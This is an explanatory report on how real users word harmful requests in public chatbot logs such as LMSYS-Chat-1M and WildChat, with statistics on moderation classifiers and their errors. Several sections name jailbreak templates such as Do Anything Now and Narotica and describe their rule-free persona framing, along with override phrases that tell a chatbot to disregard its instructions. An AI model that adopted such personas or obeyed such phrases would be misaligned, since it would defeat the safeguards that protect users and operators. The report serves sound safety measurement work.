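# How real users phrase harmful requests in public chatbot logs

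## What are the public chat logs, and what counts as a harmful request in them?

A public chat log is a collection of conversations that real users had with a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed messages with text from a large language model. The companies behind the popular chatbots hold by far the most conversations but seldom publish any. Since 2023, several research groups have therefore run free chatbots and released the conversations. Most research on how people phrase harmful requests uses two of these logs. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1.04 million conversations with models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families.

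Some users in these logs made harmful requests, which are messages asking for content that the service's rules or a study's labels treat as harmful. The definition depends on what the user asks for, regardless of the wording, which varies a great deal. One user states the request in a sentence, another builds a story around it, and a third pastes in a page of text from the internet meant to stop the chatbot from refusing. Neither log came with labels for how requests are worded. Their harm labels come from automatic classifiers, which make a lot of mistakes.

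### Who ran the chatbots, and why people came

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website that researchers at UC Berkeley ran with partners at four other universities. From April to August 2023, visitors could chat with one model or compare two models' answers to the same question. In the "battle" mode of the site's Chatbot Arena, the two models were anonymous. The site was free and required no registration. The group regularly published a leaderboard of models to keep people interested, and by its own account most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest systems. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses. Nearly half of the conversations (490,712) were with Vicuna-13B, an open model that was the site's default.

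Asking people to compare models probably changes what they type. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) suspect this in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, and preferred WildChat for their study of how people use chatbots to write fiction. A visitor comparing two models may, for example, type a harmful request just to see which one refuses.

Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which labelled a sample of the site's early traffic by hand, quotes the notice, in which the service reserved the right to distribute users' dialogues under an open licence. Before the release, Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information. They also ran each message through OpenAI's moderation classifier. They deliberately kept the unsafe conversations so that other researchers could study them. Each record holds the text,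 the name of the model, the detected language and the classifier's output, but nothing that links two conversations by the same person.

To collect WildChat, researchers at Cornell University, two other universities and the Allen Institute for AI put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI applications. One used GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. People could use both for free without an account, but in return they had to consent twice. The first screen described what the researchers would collect and share. Users then had to confirm the sentence "I agree that my data may be published or shared" in a pop-up. Gupta and colleagues wonder how many people read it.

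Users also had different reasons for coming. WildChat's chatbots gave them free access to an OpenAI model, with no login and without the usual message limits. Gupta and colleagues guess that this drew people with little money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what users disclose about themselves in WildChat, similarly cautions that the way the log was collected may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed tasks. The Allen Institute (Ai2) says on the project's page that anonymity might encourage conversations that people would avoid on a site with registration. Links to the chatbots also circulated on Reddit. Neither log is therefore a representative sample of chatbot users, and WildChat may well contain more harmful requests than a typical service receives.

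The first WildChat release runs from 9 April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Zhao and colleagues started with 2,713,695 exchanges, each a user's message and its reply, and joined them into conversations by matching the text, IP address and browser details. They set aside 14,743 conversations for a benchmark, which left 1,039,785 from 204,736 IP addresses. About 24% of the conversations were with GPT-4. The team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, so all the conversations from those months are with GPT-3.5.

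Zhao and colleagues used software to remove personal information, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, from text in about ten languages. Later researchers found sensitive details that the software had missed and told WildChat's makers, who, according to Gupta and colleagues, took steps to remove them. WildChat also includes the time of each conversation, the user's country and state, and a scrambled ("hashed") form of the IP address. The hashed addresses allow a count of how many people used a given wording, which the LMSYS records don't, but the count is rough. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) often found near-identical story prompts under different addresses. Those could be texts that people passed around, but they think one person using several networks is the simpler explanation.

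Zhao and colleagues found that user messages average 296 tokens in WildChat (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Message lengths in WildChat vary enormously, so a minority of very long messages must be raising the average. These could be pasted documents, long story outlines or pasted jailbreaks.

Some newer logs are collected differently. *ShareChat* (2025), for instance, gathers conversations that users chose to publish through a chatbot's own "share" button, which presumably leaves out much of what people would rather keep private.

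### How a moderation classifier works

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so most studies use a program to identify harmful messages. A moderation classifier scores a text for each of several categories of harm. In an example that OpenAI gives to developers, a text scores 0.95 for hate, 0.12 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.03 for sexual content. Each score is then converted to a yes or a no, and a single yes flags the whole text. In this example, only hate gets a yes. A flagged turn is a message, from the user or the chatbot, that a classifier has flagged. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using the results to filter content, send requests to a reviewer, or act against accounts that keep submitting flagged material.

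The flags in the 2023 logs cover five broad categories, for which Zheng and colleagues give short definitions:

- Hate is content that expresses or promotes hatred on grounds such as race, religion or disability. Hateful content about a group without that protection, such as chess players, counts as harassment.
- Harassment is harassing language towards any target.
- Sexual content is content meant to arouse, with sex education excepted.
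- Violence is content that depicts death, violence or injury.
- Self-harm is content that promotes or depicts acts such as suicide or cutting.

These definitions describe what a text contains, not what the user wants it for. A murder in a detective story meets one of them because it depicts death. A polite request for help with a scam letter fits none of the five, though most services would want to refuse it. (OpenAI's current list also has a category for illicit content that mentions violence or getting a weapon.) A classifier that scores messages one at a time can also miss requests that depend on earlier messages. If a user asks for something unpleasant and then types "meaner, please", the second message contains nothing to flag.

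In 2023, Lin and colleagues measured how many toxic messages OpenAI's classifier misses. They used 10,166 opening messages, almost all in English, that people had sent to the Vicuna demo between 30 March and 12 April of that year. They set aside messages that another classifier, Google's Perspective, rated very unlikely to be toxic, and labelled the rest themselves. On the hand-labelled part of their test set, 84.3% of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were toxic (its precision), but it flagged only 11.7% of the toxic messages (its recall).

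The human labels are also judgements, made by four researchers using a definition of undesired content from earlier work on offensive language. On a trial set of 720 messages, the researchers agreed 96% of the time. A different definition would have changed the recall figure, but it's very unlikely that it would have brought it close to 100%.

Zheng and colleagues collected messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier had failed to flag, including a prompt asking the model to continue a sentence about killing a neighbour and getting away with it. On a hand-labelled set of 110 messages, the August 2023 version of the classifier scored 0.36 on a combined measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. GPT-4, given written definitions of the categories, scored 0.71. The toxic messages in the set were chosen because the earlier version had missed them, so the 0.36 is a poor guide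 to how the classifier performs on ordinary traffic. The test does show that a general-purpose model of the time could recognise a fair number of the missed messages as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues used two classifiers, OpenAI's and the open-source Detoxify, to flag toxic turns in WildChat. The two agreed on little more than a third of the user turns that either flagged. The researchers checked cases that only one classifier had caught and judged most of them toxic, so the disagreement came mainly from one classifier missing toxic turns that the other caught. After initial experiments, they set Detoxify to flag anything that scored above 0.1. This is a low threshold, and a higher one would have given a smaller count from the same conversations.

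Classifiers also change, so a count of flagged messages from 2023 reflects the classifier used that year. Running today's classifier on the same log would give a different count, perhaps most of all outside English. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes training an earlier version of the company's classifier on 69,000 artificial sentences, which were hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object such as a black blanket. This raised a combined measure of precision and recall on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The same document reports better accuracy across forty languages for the September 2024 model.

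### What happens to the flagged conversations

LMSYS-Chat-1M includes flagged conversations, with their flags attached. WildChat counts a conversation as toxic if either classifier flags any turn in it, whether the user's or the chatbot's. Its public versions leave out toxic conversations entirely, so one obscene reply also removes the thirty harmless messages in the same chat.

The rule matters more now that the log has grown. The enlarged release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 31 July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*). Of its two versions, only the one with "Full" in its name contains the flagged conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which took its training data from WildChat, gives the size of both public versions and reports that the larger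 one leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations. Deshmukh and colleagues, who worked with the Full version, give its total.

| Release | Period | Conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | kept, with the classifier's output |
| WildChat, as in the 2024 paper | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1,039,785 | kept |
| WildChat-1M, public version | the same | 837,989 | left out |
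| WildChat-4.8M-Full | April 2023 to July 2025 | 4,743,336 | kept |
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | the same | 3,199,860 | left out |

A researcher counting harmful requests in a public version of WildChat will count only those that two classifiers missed. Deshmukh and colleagues still found many erotic and explicit prompts, and some toxic ones, in the part of WildChat labelled "non-toxic". A count from a public version can't represent the whole log, so the first thing to check about any WildChat figure is which version it comes from. At least 758,979 conversations appear in both public versions, so their counts shouldn't be added together.

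Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes in daily traffic in the later months and traced them to large numbers of prompts with identical wording for tasks such as translation. These prompts appear to come from software using the free chatbot as a back end, not from people typing. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. The user-simulator study filtered by wording instead. It discarded every conversation whose opening message contained a run of seven words that appeared more than 100 times in the collection, which cut about a million English conversations to 247,830. This filter makes sense for studying ordinary talk, but it would badly distort a study of harmful requests because it would also remove popular jailbreaks, which repeat the same wording hundreds of times.

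### What the user asks for, and how the user words it

Suppose a user wants an insulting message about a colleague, Dan, who takes credit for other people's work. The request is mild, but it counts as harmful because it asks for harassing language about a real person. The user can phrase it in several ways without changing what it asks for.

A user may type, "Write a nasty message about my colleague Dan, who takes credit for my work." This is a plain request because it states what the user wants and adds no framing to get past a refusal. It would still be a plain request if the user added "please" and "thank you."

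In a reframed request, the user invents a story, role, profession or good purpose for a harmful request. For example, a user who wants an email attacking a coworker might write, "I'm working on a sitcom about an office. Write the scene where the heroine emails everyone what she really thinks of Dan, who takes credit for her work." Reframed requests are hard to count because the log doesn't show whether the sitcom exists. If it does, the user wanted a scene and wasn't disguising anything. Researchers have only the text, so they have to guess.

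A third user pastes in several paragraphs from an internet forum, with instructions for the chatbot to play a character who has no rules and answers everything. The text ends with a space for a question, where the user types the plain sentence about Dan. This is a jailbreak template, a reusable text that somebody else usually wrote. The next person may paste the same paragraphs with a quite different request at the end. Templates are the easiest wording to find in a log because a computer can search for repeated text.

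Finally, the user may write in Spanish: "Escribe un mensaje insultante sobre mi compañero Dan, que se atribuye mi trabajo." This is also a plain request. Spanish speakers can invent a sitcom or paste a template too, so the share of requests that are "not in English" overlaps with the shares that are plain, reframed or inside a template. Using another language is not on its own a sign of evasion, since most people who write to a chatbot in Spanish presumably do so because they speak it.

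Classifiers mix up toxic wording, harmful requests and jailbreak techniques. In their blog post on the dataset, Lin and colleagues give two prompts that contain no toxic words. One is a polite request for a ranking of races by IQ, which is harmful only because of what it asks for. The other is the opening of a template that invites the chatbot to become a character who can do anything. It doesn't ask for anything harmful yet, so the harm is in the technique. A program that looks for toxic words may miss both prompts, but flag a user who pastes in an insulting message they received and asks how to answer it. The share of flagged messages is therefore weak evidence of how people word harmful requests.

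### Three meanings of "jailbreak"

The word "jailbreak" adds a confusion of its own, because the studies of these logs use it for different things.

Lin and colleagues identified jailbreaking from the prompt. They labeled a message "jailbreaking" when the user was deliberately trying to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, whether or not the trick worked. Zhao and colleagues also started from the prompt, but more narrowly, by counting how often each of the seven most prominent jailbreak texts in WildChat occurred.

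Zheng and colleagues don't test whether the user tried a jailbreak technique. In their table of "jailbreak conversations", an "attempt" is any conversation in which the classifier flagged something the user wrote. A flagged request for an erotic story counts as an attempt even if the user asked for it directly.

The remaining meaning concerns the outcome. Zheng and colleagues record a "success" when the classifier flags something the model wrote, and Zhao and colleagues use flagged replies to judge whether each of their seven templates worked. Neither rule requires the model to have had a safeguard to break. Zheng and colleagues describe Vicuna as a model without safety-related training, so many of its "successes" may be cases where it answered a request it had never been trained to refuse.

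Take one conversation about Dan. The user pastes a template with the plain sentence at the end, the classifier flags nothing, and the chatbot declines. The user then writes, with no template, that Dan is a lying, worthless idiot and that everyone should hear it. The classifier flags this as harassment. The chatbot suggests a talk with the manager, and the user gives up. Going by technique, this is a jailbreak, because of the first message. Going by flagged user messages it is one too, but because of the second message, which contains no technique. Going by outcome there was no jailbreak at all. Small changes to the story give other results:

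| What happens | Technique in the prompt | Flagged user message | Flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation as told above | yes | yes | no |
| The user gives up after the first refusal | yes | no | no |
| The user never pastes a template and only writes the angry message; the chatbot declines | no | yes | no |
| The user types only the plain sentence, which gets no flag; the chatbot writes the insults, which do | no | no | yes |

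Zhao and colleagues found that the classifiers flagged a larger share of chatbot turns than of user turns in WildChat conversations from April and May 2023. Each user message in WildChat has one reply, so some flagged replies must have followed messages that were not flagged.

The number of jailbreaks can vary greatly depending on whether it includes all attempts or only successful ones. In Zheng and colleagues' table of 2023 data, Vicuna-13B has 15,925 attempts and 13,463 successes, a drop of about a sixth. Llama-2-13B-chat, a Meta model with much stricter safety training, has 831 attempts and 53 successes, which differ by a factor of about fifteen.

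The same disagreement turns up when researchers reuse the labels. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging whether text breaks a safety policy, audits ToxicChat's labels. Some records had an empty or missing reply. Under a rule based on the reply, such an exchange is safe, since an empty reply can't help anyone do harm. ToxicChat's annotators were judging the prompt, so they may still have labeled the same record toxic or a jailbreak.

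Studies that use the same definition may still count different units. Lin and colleagues counted opening messages, so their figures leave out tricks that a user spread over several turns. Zheng and colleagues counted conversations, so a conversation with one flagged message counts the same as one with forty. Zhao and colleagues counted every occurrence of their seven templates, so one user who pastes the same text every evening adds to the total each time.

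## How much of the traffic is harmful, and what do people ask for?

OpenAI's classifier flagged 54,427 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 5.4%, and 6.05% of user turns in WildChat. These percentages measure different things. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation if any message in it was flagged, including the chatbot's, while Zhao and colleagues scored each WildChat message separately.

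Zhao and colleagues also ran the LMSYS log through OpenAI's classifier, which allows a fairer comparison with WildChat. According to their figures, as quoted in *ShareChat*, the classifier flagged 3.08% of user turns in LMSYS, about half the WildChat rate. It flagged a larger share of the chatbots' turns in LMSYS (4.12%), so some of the 54,427 conversations were probably counted only because of something a chatbot wrote.

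The choice of classifier matters about as much as the choice of log. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns, at least one of the two classifiers flagged 10.46%, and both flagged 3.73%. A writer can therefore pick a low or high figure from the same messages. The true share could be higher than 10.46%, because both classifiers can miss the same message.

*ShareChat* used the same two classifiers, with the same Detoxify threshold, on conversations that people had published from five commercial chatbots up to October 2025. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9% of user turns and Detoxify flagged 4.1%, both lower than in WildChat. Rates also varied by service, with OpenAI's classifier flagging 1.3% of user turns on Perplexity, which people mostly use for search, and 4.0% on Grok. Users chose which of these chats to publish, so the lower rates don't show that users' behavior has improved.

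| Log | What the count covers | Classifier | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2023 | conversations, with a flag on either side | OpenAI | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2023 | user turns | OpenAI | 3.08% |
| WildChat, 2023–24 | user turns | OpenAI | 6.05% |
| WildChat, 2023–24 | user turns | Detoxify | 8.12% |
| WildChat, 2023–24 | user turns | either | 10.46% |
| WildChat, 2023–24 | user turns | both | 3.73% |
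| *ShareChat*, 2023–25 | user turns | OpenAI | 2.9% |
| *ShareChat*, 2023–25 | user turns | Detoxify | 4.1% |

In *sharetrawl* (2026), a larger collection of published chats, Detoxify flagged 1.69% of two million turns, while Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.80% of the same turns. Detoxify's threshold was 0.5, much higher than the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues used, which must account for part of the gap.

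### Most of the flagged requests are sexual

Zheng and colleagues break down the flagged LMSYS conversations by category. A conversation can fall into several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62.4% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 38.9% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17.5% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 6.6% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 1.6% |

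In WildChat, sexual content makes up 88.5% of toxic user turns. Part of the difference from LMSYS again comes from the unit of counting. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) counted flags on user turns in the English part of the LMSYS log. They found at least one flag on 3.65% of turns and a sexual flag on 2.58%. About 71% of flagged turns were therefore sexual, which is closer to WildChat's share but still well below it.

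In these two logs, "harmful" mostly means erotic. It's debatable whether a sexual story about two adults harms anyone, and services have different rules about writing one. The sexual category also includes sexual content about children, which is far more serious. OpenAI's classifier labels that content separately, but Zheng and colleagues' table puts all sexual content in one row, so it doesn't show how many of the 33,968 conversations involve children.

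Requests for help with weapons or crime are a small part of the flags. One reason is that the classifier of the time had no category for most of them. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares the categories of several moderation tools and finds no OpenAI category for non-violent crime. It places weapons of mass destruction under OpenAI's "violence" category. Zheng and colleagues also use a question about making a bomb as their example of violent content. The violence row in their table therefore mixes bomb questions with fight scenes from fantasy novels.

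Classifiers with categories for crime and weapons give some idea of what the 2023 flags leave out. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how chatbots refuse, sorted harmful LMSYS prompts with Llama Guard 3, which has fourteen categories. The study sampled sixty prompts to preserve the log's natural mix of categories, but capped the number from each. Going by its table, fifteen were about sexual content, fifteen about child sexual exploitation, fourteen about hate and six about sex crimes. Two were about violent crime, and none were about non-violent crime or weapons of mass destruction. The sample is small, but the cap reduced the share of the largest categories, so the full log should be skewed even further toward them.

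The *sharetrawl* labels give a rather different picture. A language model read whole conversations and chose from a longer list of harms. It flagged 14,998 of 243,997 conversations, 12,564 of them for misinformation. Only 1,921 got the sexual label. The labels for illicit activity, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction appear 1,908 times in total, so they cover at most 0.8% of the conversations. Because the model also read the chatbot's replies, a false answer to an innocent question could count as misinformation. Published chats also differ from private ones. Still, adding "misinformation" to a study's list of harms can reduce erotica from the dominant category to a modest one, even when users' requests are the same.

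### ToxicChat: what people found when they read the messages

Classifiers make mistakes, so somebody has to read the messages to learn how many are really toxic. Lin and colleagues did this for ToxicChat, their sample of opening messages from the Vicuna demo in March and April 2023, which excludes messages with fewer than three words. The four researchers labelled the messages themselves instead of hiring crowd workers, because the messages might still contain personal details.

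The researchers found 7.22% of their 720 trial messages toxic. To reduce the number of harmless messages they had to read after that, they used Perspective to set aside those it scored as safest. They chose the cut-off on the trial set, where it would have missed one in 48 toxic messages. The filter set aside 4,668 of the next 7,599 messages, which went into the dataset as non-toxic without anyone reading them. The researchers labelled the other 2,931, and later another 2,756 to enlarge the test set. Two people reviewed each of these messages and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then used GPT-4 to check the messages marked non-toxic for toxic ones they had missed.

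Of the 10,166 messages in the finished dataset, about 720 (7.10%) were toxic and about 180 (1.75%) were jailbreaking attempts. Lin and colleagues' blog post gives slightly higher rates, 7.18% and 1.78%. If Perspective missed toxic messages throughout at the rate seen in the trial, the shortcut lowered the toxic share only slightly, from a true value of about 7.25%.

Lin and colleagues then tested detectors on the hand-labelled part of the test set:

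| Detector | Precision | Recall | Jailbreaking messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| A small model trained on ToxicChat itself | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Perspective flagged almost no messages, though it was nearly always right about the ones it did flag. HateBERT found most of the toxic messages, but it also flagged about fifteen harmless messages for each toxic one. Neither would be much use for estimating how many harmful requests a log contains.

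Lin and colleagues blame the training data. A classifier trained on social media learns to recognize hateful opinions, but chatbot users mostly ask questions and give instructions, often politely. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the same small model separately on ToxicChat and on six other toxicity datasets. The ToxicChat version scored 72.1 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The best of the others, trained on abuse directed at conversational agents, scored 51.6, and a version trained on all six combined scored 42.7. Adding the chatbot's reply to the user's message made no real difference, which surprised the researchers, who had expected a refusal or a toxic answer to help identify toxic messages.

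These results can't reliably be used to correct the flag counts. The precision and recall of OpenAI's classifier imply about seven toxic messages for every one it flagged. Zeng and colleagues found a flag on 4.03% of opening turns in the English LMSYS log. Multiplying that by seven gives 28%, about four times the share that human readers found toxic on the same website. The classifier changed during 2023 and the traffic may have changed too, so the factor of seven applies only to the fortnight and the test it came from.

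Detectors have since improved, but ToxicChat is still hard for them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 for two small classifiers over seven tests of harmful prompts, including ToxicChat, but an average can hide a low score on one test. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares fifteen classifiers, the larger version of Qwen3Guard scores 86 on prompts from another safety dataset, Aegis 2.0, but 58 on ToxicChat. Its ToxicChat score is far above the 20.6 of OpenAI's 2023 classifier but below the 72.1 of the small 2023 model trained on ToxicChat's own labels. The two studies may not have scored exactly the same messages. Even so, I would not expect an old, small model to score higher unless part of the task was matching those four annotators' views of what is toxic.

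### Two detectors that barely agree

Zeng and colleagues (a different team from Zheng and colleagues, who released the log) studied how often users mistreat the chatbot itself. They compared two detectors on all 1,498,473 user turns in the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

One detector used lists of word patterns, each matching a phrase and its common variations, such as "you are useless" and "you're so useless." The patterns covered eight kinds of language: profanity, insults, threats, jailbreak phrases, sexual pressure, demanding speech, hatred of a group, and false claims of authority. In messages longer than 800 characters, most matches counted only if they were near the beginning or the end, because the middle of a long message is often pasted text. The other detector used the OpenAI labels that come with the log, limited to harassment and hate.

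| | Harassment or hate label | No such label |
|---|---|---|
| Word pattern found | 3,240 | 28,515 |
| No word pattern | 13,244 | 1,453,474 |

The detectors agree on 97.2% of turns, but nearly all of that agreement is on turns where neither detector found anything (bottom right corner). Two detectors that each flag one or two turns in a hundred would agree on most turns even if they flagged turns at random.

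Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have been gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each detector had flagged as many turns as it did, but at random, the two would have agreed on 96.8% of turns and both flagged about 350. They agreed on 97.2% and both flagged 3,240. Kappa is (0.9721 − 0.9683) / (1 − 0.9683), or about 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same calculation on the WildChat percentages gives about 0.49 for OpenAI's classifier and Detoxify, which, unlike the first pair, are both meant to detect toxic text.

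The figure is low because the word patterns and the moderation labels detect different things. Suppose a user types, "Stop apologising and just answer me." That matches a pattern for demanding speech but contains nothing hateful for a content classifier to flag. If another user politely asks for a racist joke, the joke may get a hate label, but no pattern matches because the user hasn't insulted or threatened the chatbot.

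To check this, Zeng and colleagues took 223 turns that had a harassment or hate label but matched no word pattern. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, judged 8.1% of them to be aimed at the chatbot. The rest were mainly requests for toxic content, such as racist stories. Many were copies of one template for making the model say something toxic while speaking as a member of some group. Among turns that both detectors had flagged, 35% were aimed at the chatbot, and most of the others were erotica and role-play full of swearing.

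The moderation labels mostly pick up what people ask chatbots to write. This makes them a poor measure of abuse towards chatbots, but it is mildly reassuring for anyone using them to count harmful requests. The labels will miss jailbreak phrases that contain no toxic words. The word patterns were good at identifying those phrases, and the judge accepted 82.4% of the jailbreak matches in its sample.

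Among the other patterns, the judge accepted 73.1% of the matches for sexual pressure, 30% for insults, 11.5% for profanity and one of the 76 for group hatred. Many of the "demanding" matches were ordinary classification tasks that required a yes-or-no answer. Word patterns and harassment labels together marked 3.00% of user turns, but after correcting for errors, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% contained real mistreatment. One author relabelled 107 of the judge's items without seeing its answers and mostly agreed with it, but this check covered no word patterns other than those for profanity.

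Repetition also inflates the counts. In the study, 37.4% of flagged turns were exact copies of an earlier flagged turn, so there were considerably fewer different requests than flagged turns.

### What a flag misses, and what it wrongly includes

Some of the requests that classifiers miss are surprisingly blunt. Zheng and colleagues found that the August 2023 version of OpenAI's classifier failed to flag a one-line request for a story involving rape and another for help with an erotic story, both in everyday English. An earlier version missed a racist statement written as two lines of computer code, though the odd format could explain that.

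Classifiers can also miss harmful prompts from specialised fields, where a dangerous question may use only professional vocabulary. When *ExpGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on prompts from these fields, OpenAI's moderation tool scored between 0 and 1 out of 100 on F1. The researchers assembled the prompts for the test, so the result doesn't show how many such questions real users ask, but a log could contain many of them with very few flagged.

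Zeng and colleagues checked for missed cases by reading 29 turns that neither of their detectors had flagged. Four (nearly 14%) contained mistreatment by their definition, and three of those used templates that asked for content or pressed for role-play. This rate is too uncertain to apply to the other 1.4 million unflagged turns, because all 29 came from one small part of the log and the confidence interval runs from about 5% to 31%.

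Some flagged messages are clearly not harmful requests. Of the hand-labelled ToxicChat messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, about one in six was not toxic. Word patterns also don't separate using a phrase from quoting it, so Zeng and colleagues' judge had to reject pasted passages, fiction, and requests to translate or classify somebody else's insults.

Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifier was accurate on highly toxic text but much less accurate on the rest. A sample of only flagged messages will therefore contain a larger share of crude, explicit requests, and a smaller share of polite ones, than the full log.

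## How often do users paste a ready-made jailbreak?

Most people who made harmful requests in these logs did not use a ready-made jailbreak. Jailbreak templates probably make up 4% to 10% of the messages that classifiers flagged in 2023 and 2024. Nobody has published that share directly, so it has to be estimated by dividing one published count by another, and the result depends a good deal on which counts are used.

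### Seven templates in WildChat

Zhao and colleagues noticed that many jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of texts circulating online. The table gives their counts for the seven most prominent. The last column shows the share of replies that either classifier flagged, and it reflects the OpenAI models of 2023 and early 2024.

| Template | Occurrences | Users | Occurrences per user | Replies flagged |
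|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

The occurrences add up to 9,845. WildChat has 2,639,415 user turns, of which at least one classifier flagged 10.46% and OpenAI's flagged 6.05%. That gives two shares:

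- Either classifier: 2,639,415 × 0.1046 ≈ 276,000 flagged turns, and 9,845 / 276,000 ≈ 3.6%.
- OpenAI's classifier: 2,639,415 × 0.0605 ≈ 160,000 flagged turns, and 9,845 / 160,000 ≈ 6.2%.

This assumes that an occurrence is a message. Zhao and colleagues don't state their unit, but they judged each template by the chatbot's response to "such a prompt", and each response answers one message. If they counted conversations instead, the share should be calculated from the roughly 202,000 toxic conversations that the public version of the log leaves out. That gives 4.9%, which is in the same range.

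Some of the 9,845 messages may also be missing from the flagged turns, since OpenAI's classifier caught only about one in ten of the jailbreaking messages in ToxicChat. If the classifiers missed every message that used one of the seven templates, all 9,845 would have to be added to the flagged total, and the shares would fall only slightly, to 3.4% and 5.8%.

The more serious gap is that the count leaves out all templates outside the top seven. If "most prominent" means most frequent, no other template occurred more than 274 times, the total for JailMommy. Doubling the count would take at least 36 more templates of that size. Many rarer templates could still add up to that many messages. So could edited copies, if the count missed them, since Zhao and colleagues don't explain how closely a message had to match a template.

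Few people pasted these templates. The user column adds up to 1,297, and some people probably tried more than one template, so at most 0.6% of WildChat's 204,736 IP addresses sent any of the seven. Do Anything Now (DAN) had the most users, but they used it only four or five times each on average. Narotica had fewer than half as many users but appeared far more often. A template only affects the conversation it is in, so anyone who wants to keep using it has to paste it into every new chat.

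Sexual content is the main use here too. Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan, which seem from their names to be for sexual content, account for 6,470 of the occurrences, or 66%. DAN is a general-purpose template that can be used with any request, including a harmless one. That may partly explain why the classifiers flagged so few of the replies to it, though the models may also have refused it more often.

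Counting messages probably understates how much of the flagged traffic involved a template. Narotica, the one template that Zhao and colleagues print in full, sets up an interactive story that the user continues in later messages. Those messages may be explicit enough to be flagged, but they contain none of the template's wording. If a user pastes the template once and then sends nine flagged replies, only one of the ten messages counts as a template message, although all ten belong to the same jailbreak.

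### A hand check of a WildChat sample

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) also used the WildChat log in *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study of how jailbreak detectors lose accuracy as new jailbreaks appear. They needed ordinary messages to test for false alarms, so they took a sample of WildChat messages from 2023 and looked for jailbreaks to remove. They sent each message to Mistral, an open model, ran the answers through OpenAI's classifier, and read the 1,200 messages whose answers the classifier flagged.

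Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among the 1,200 messages they read. That is 4.5% of those messages and about 0.27% of the whole sample. The 4.5% falls between the two WildChat shares above. The other 1,146 messages contained no jailbreak, but the classifier had still flagged Mistral's responses to them. Piet and colleagues explain that a weakly safety-trained model sometimes just answers a harmful request, and that the classifier sometimes flags harmless text because of a word such as "wound".

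The agreement is encouraging, but the two counts cover different things. Piet and colleagues looked for jailbreaks that work with any request, which is close to what "template" means here, and they weren't limited to seven templates. However, they would have missed any template that Mistral refused. They also describe WildChat as limited to benign chats, which would fit the public version. A sample from that version would contain fewer jailbreaks than the full log.

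### Override phrases in LMSYS-Chat-1M

There is no comparable count of named templates for the LMSYS log. The closest work is by Zeng and colleagues, whose word patterns include sixteen for override phrases, which tell the chatbot to disregard its instructions or behave as a model with no restrictions.

The patterns for override phrases matched 6,403 of the 1,498,473 user turns in English, or 0.43%. After correcting for false matches, Zeng and colleagues estimate the share at 0.35%. At least one of their two detectors, the word patterns or the moderation labels, marked 4.96% of turns. Override phrases therefore make up about 8.7% of marked turns before the correction (0.43 / 4.96) and about 7.1% after it (0.35 / 4.96).

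The 4.96% is a poor measure of harmful requests, though, because it includes people swearing at the chatbot and many innocent messages that matched a pattern for demanding speech. Unlike the 0.35%, it also hasn't been corrected for false matches. The moderation labels alone marked 3.65% of turns, which would make the share 0.35 / 3.65 ≈ 9.6%. If no turn had both an override phrase and a moderation flag, the two groups would add up to 4.00% of turns and the share would be about 8.8%. A range of 7% to 10% covers all these estimates.

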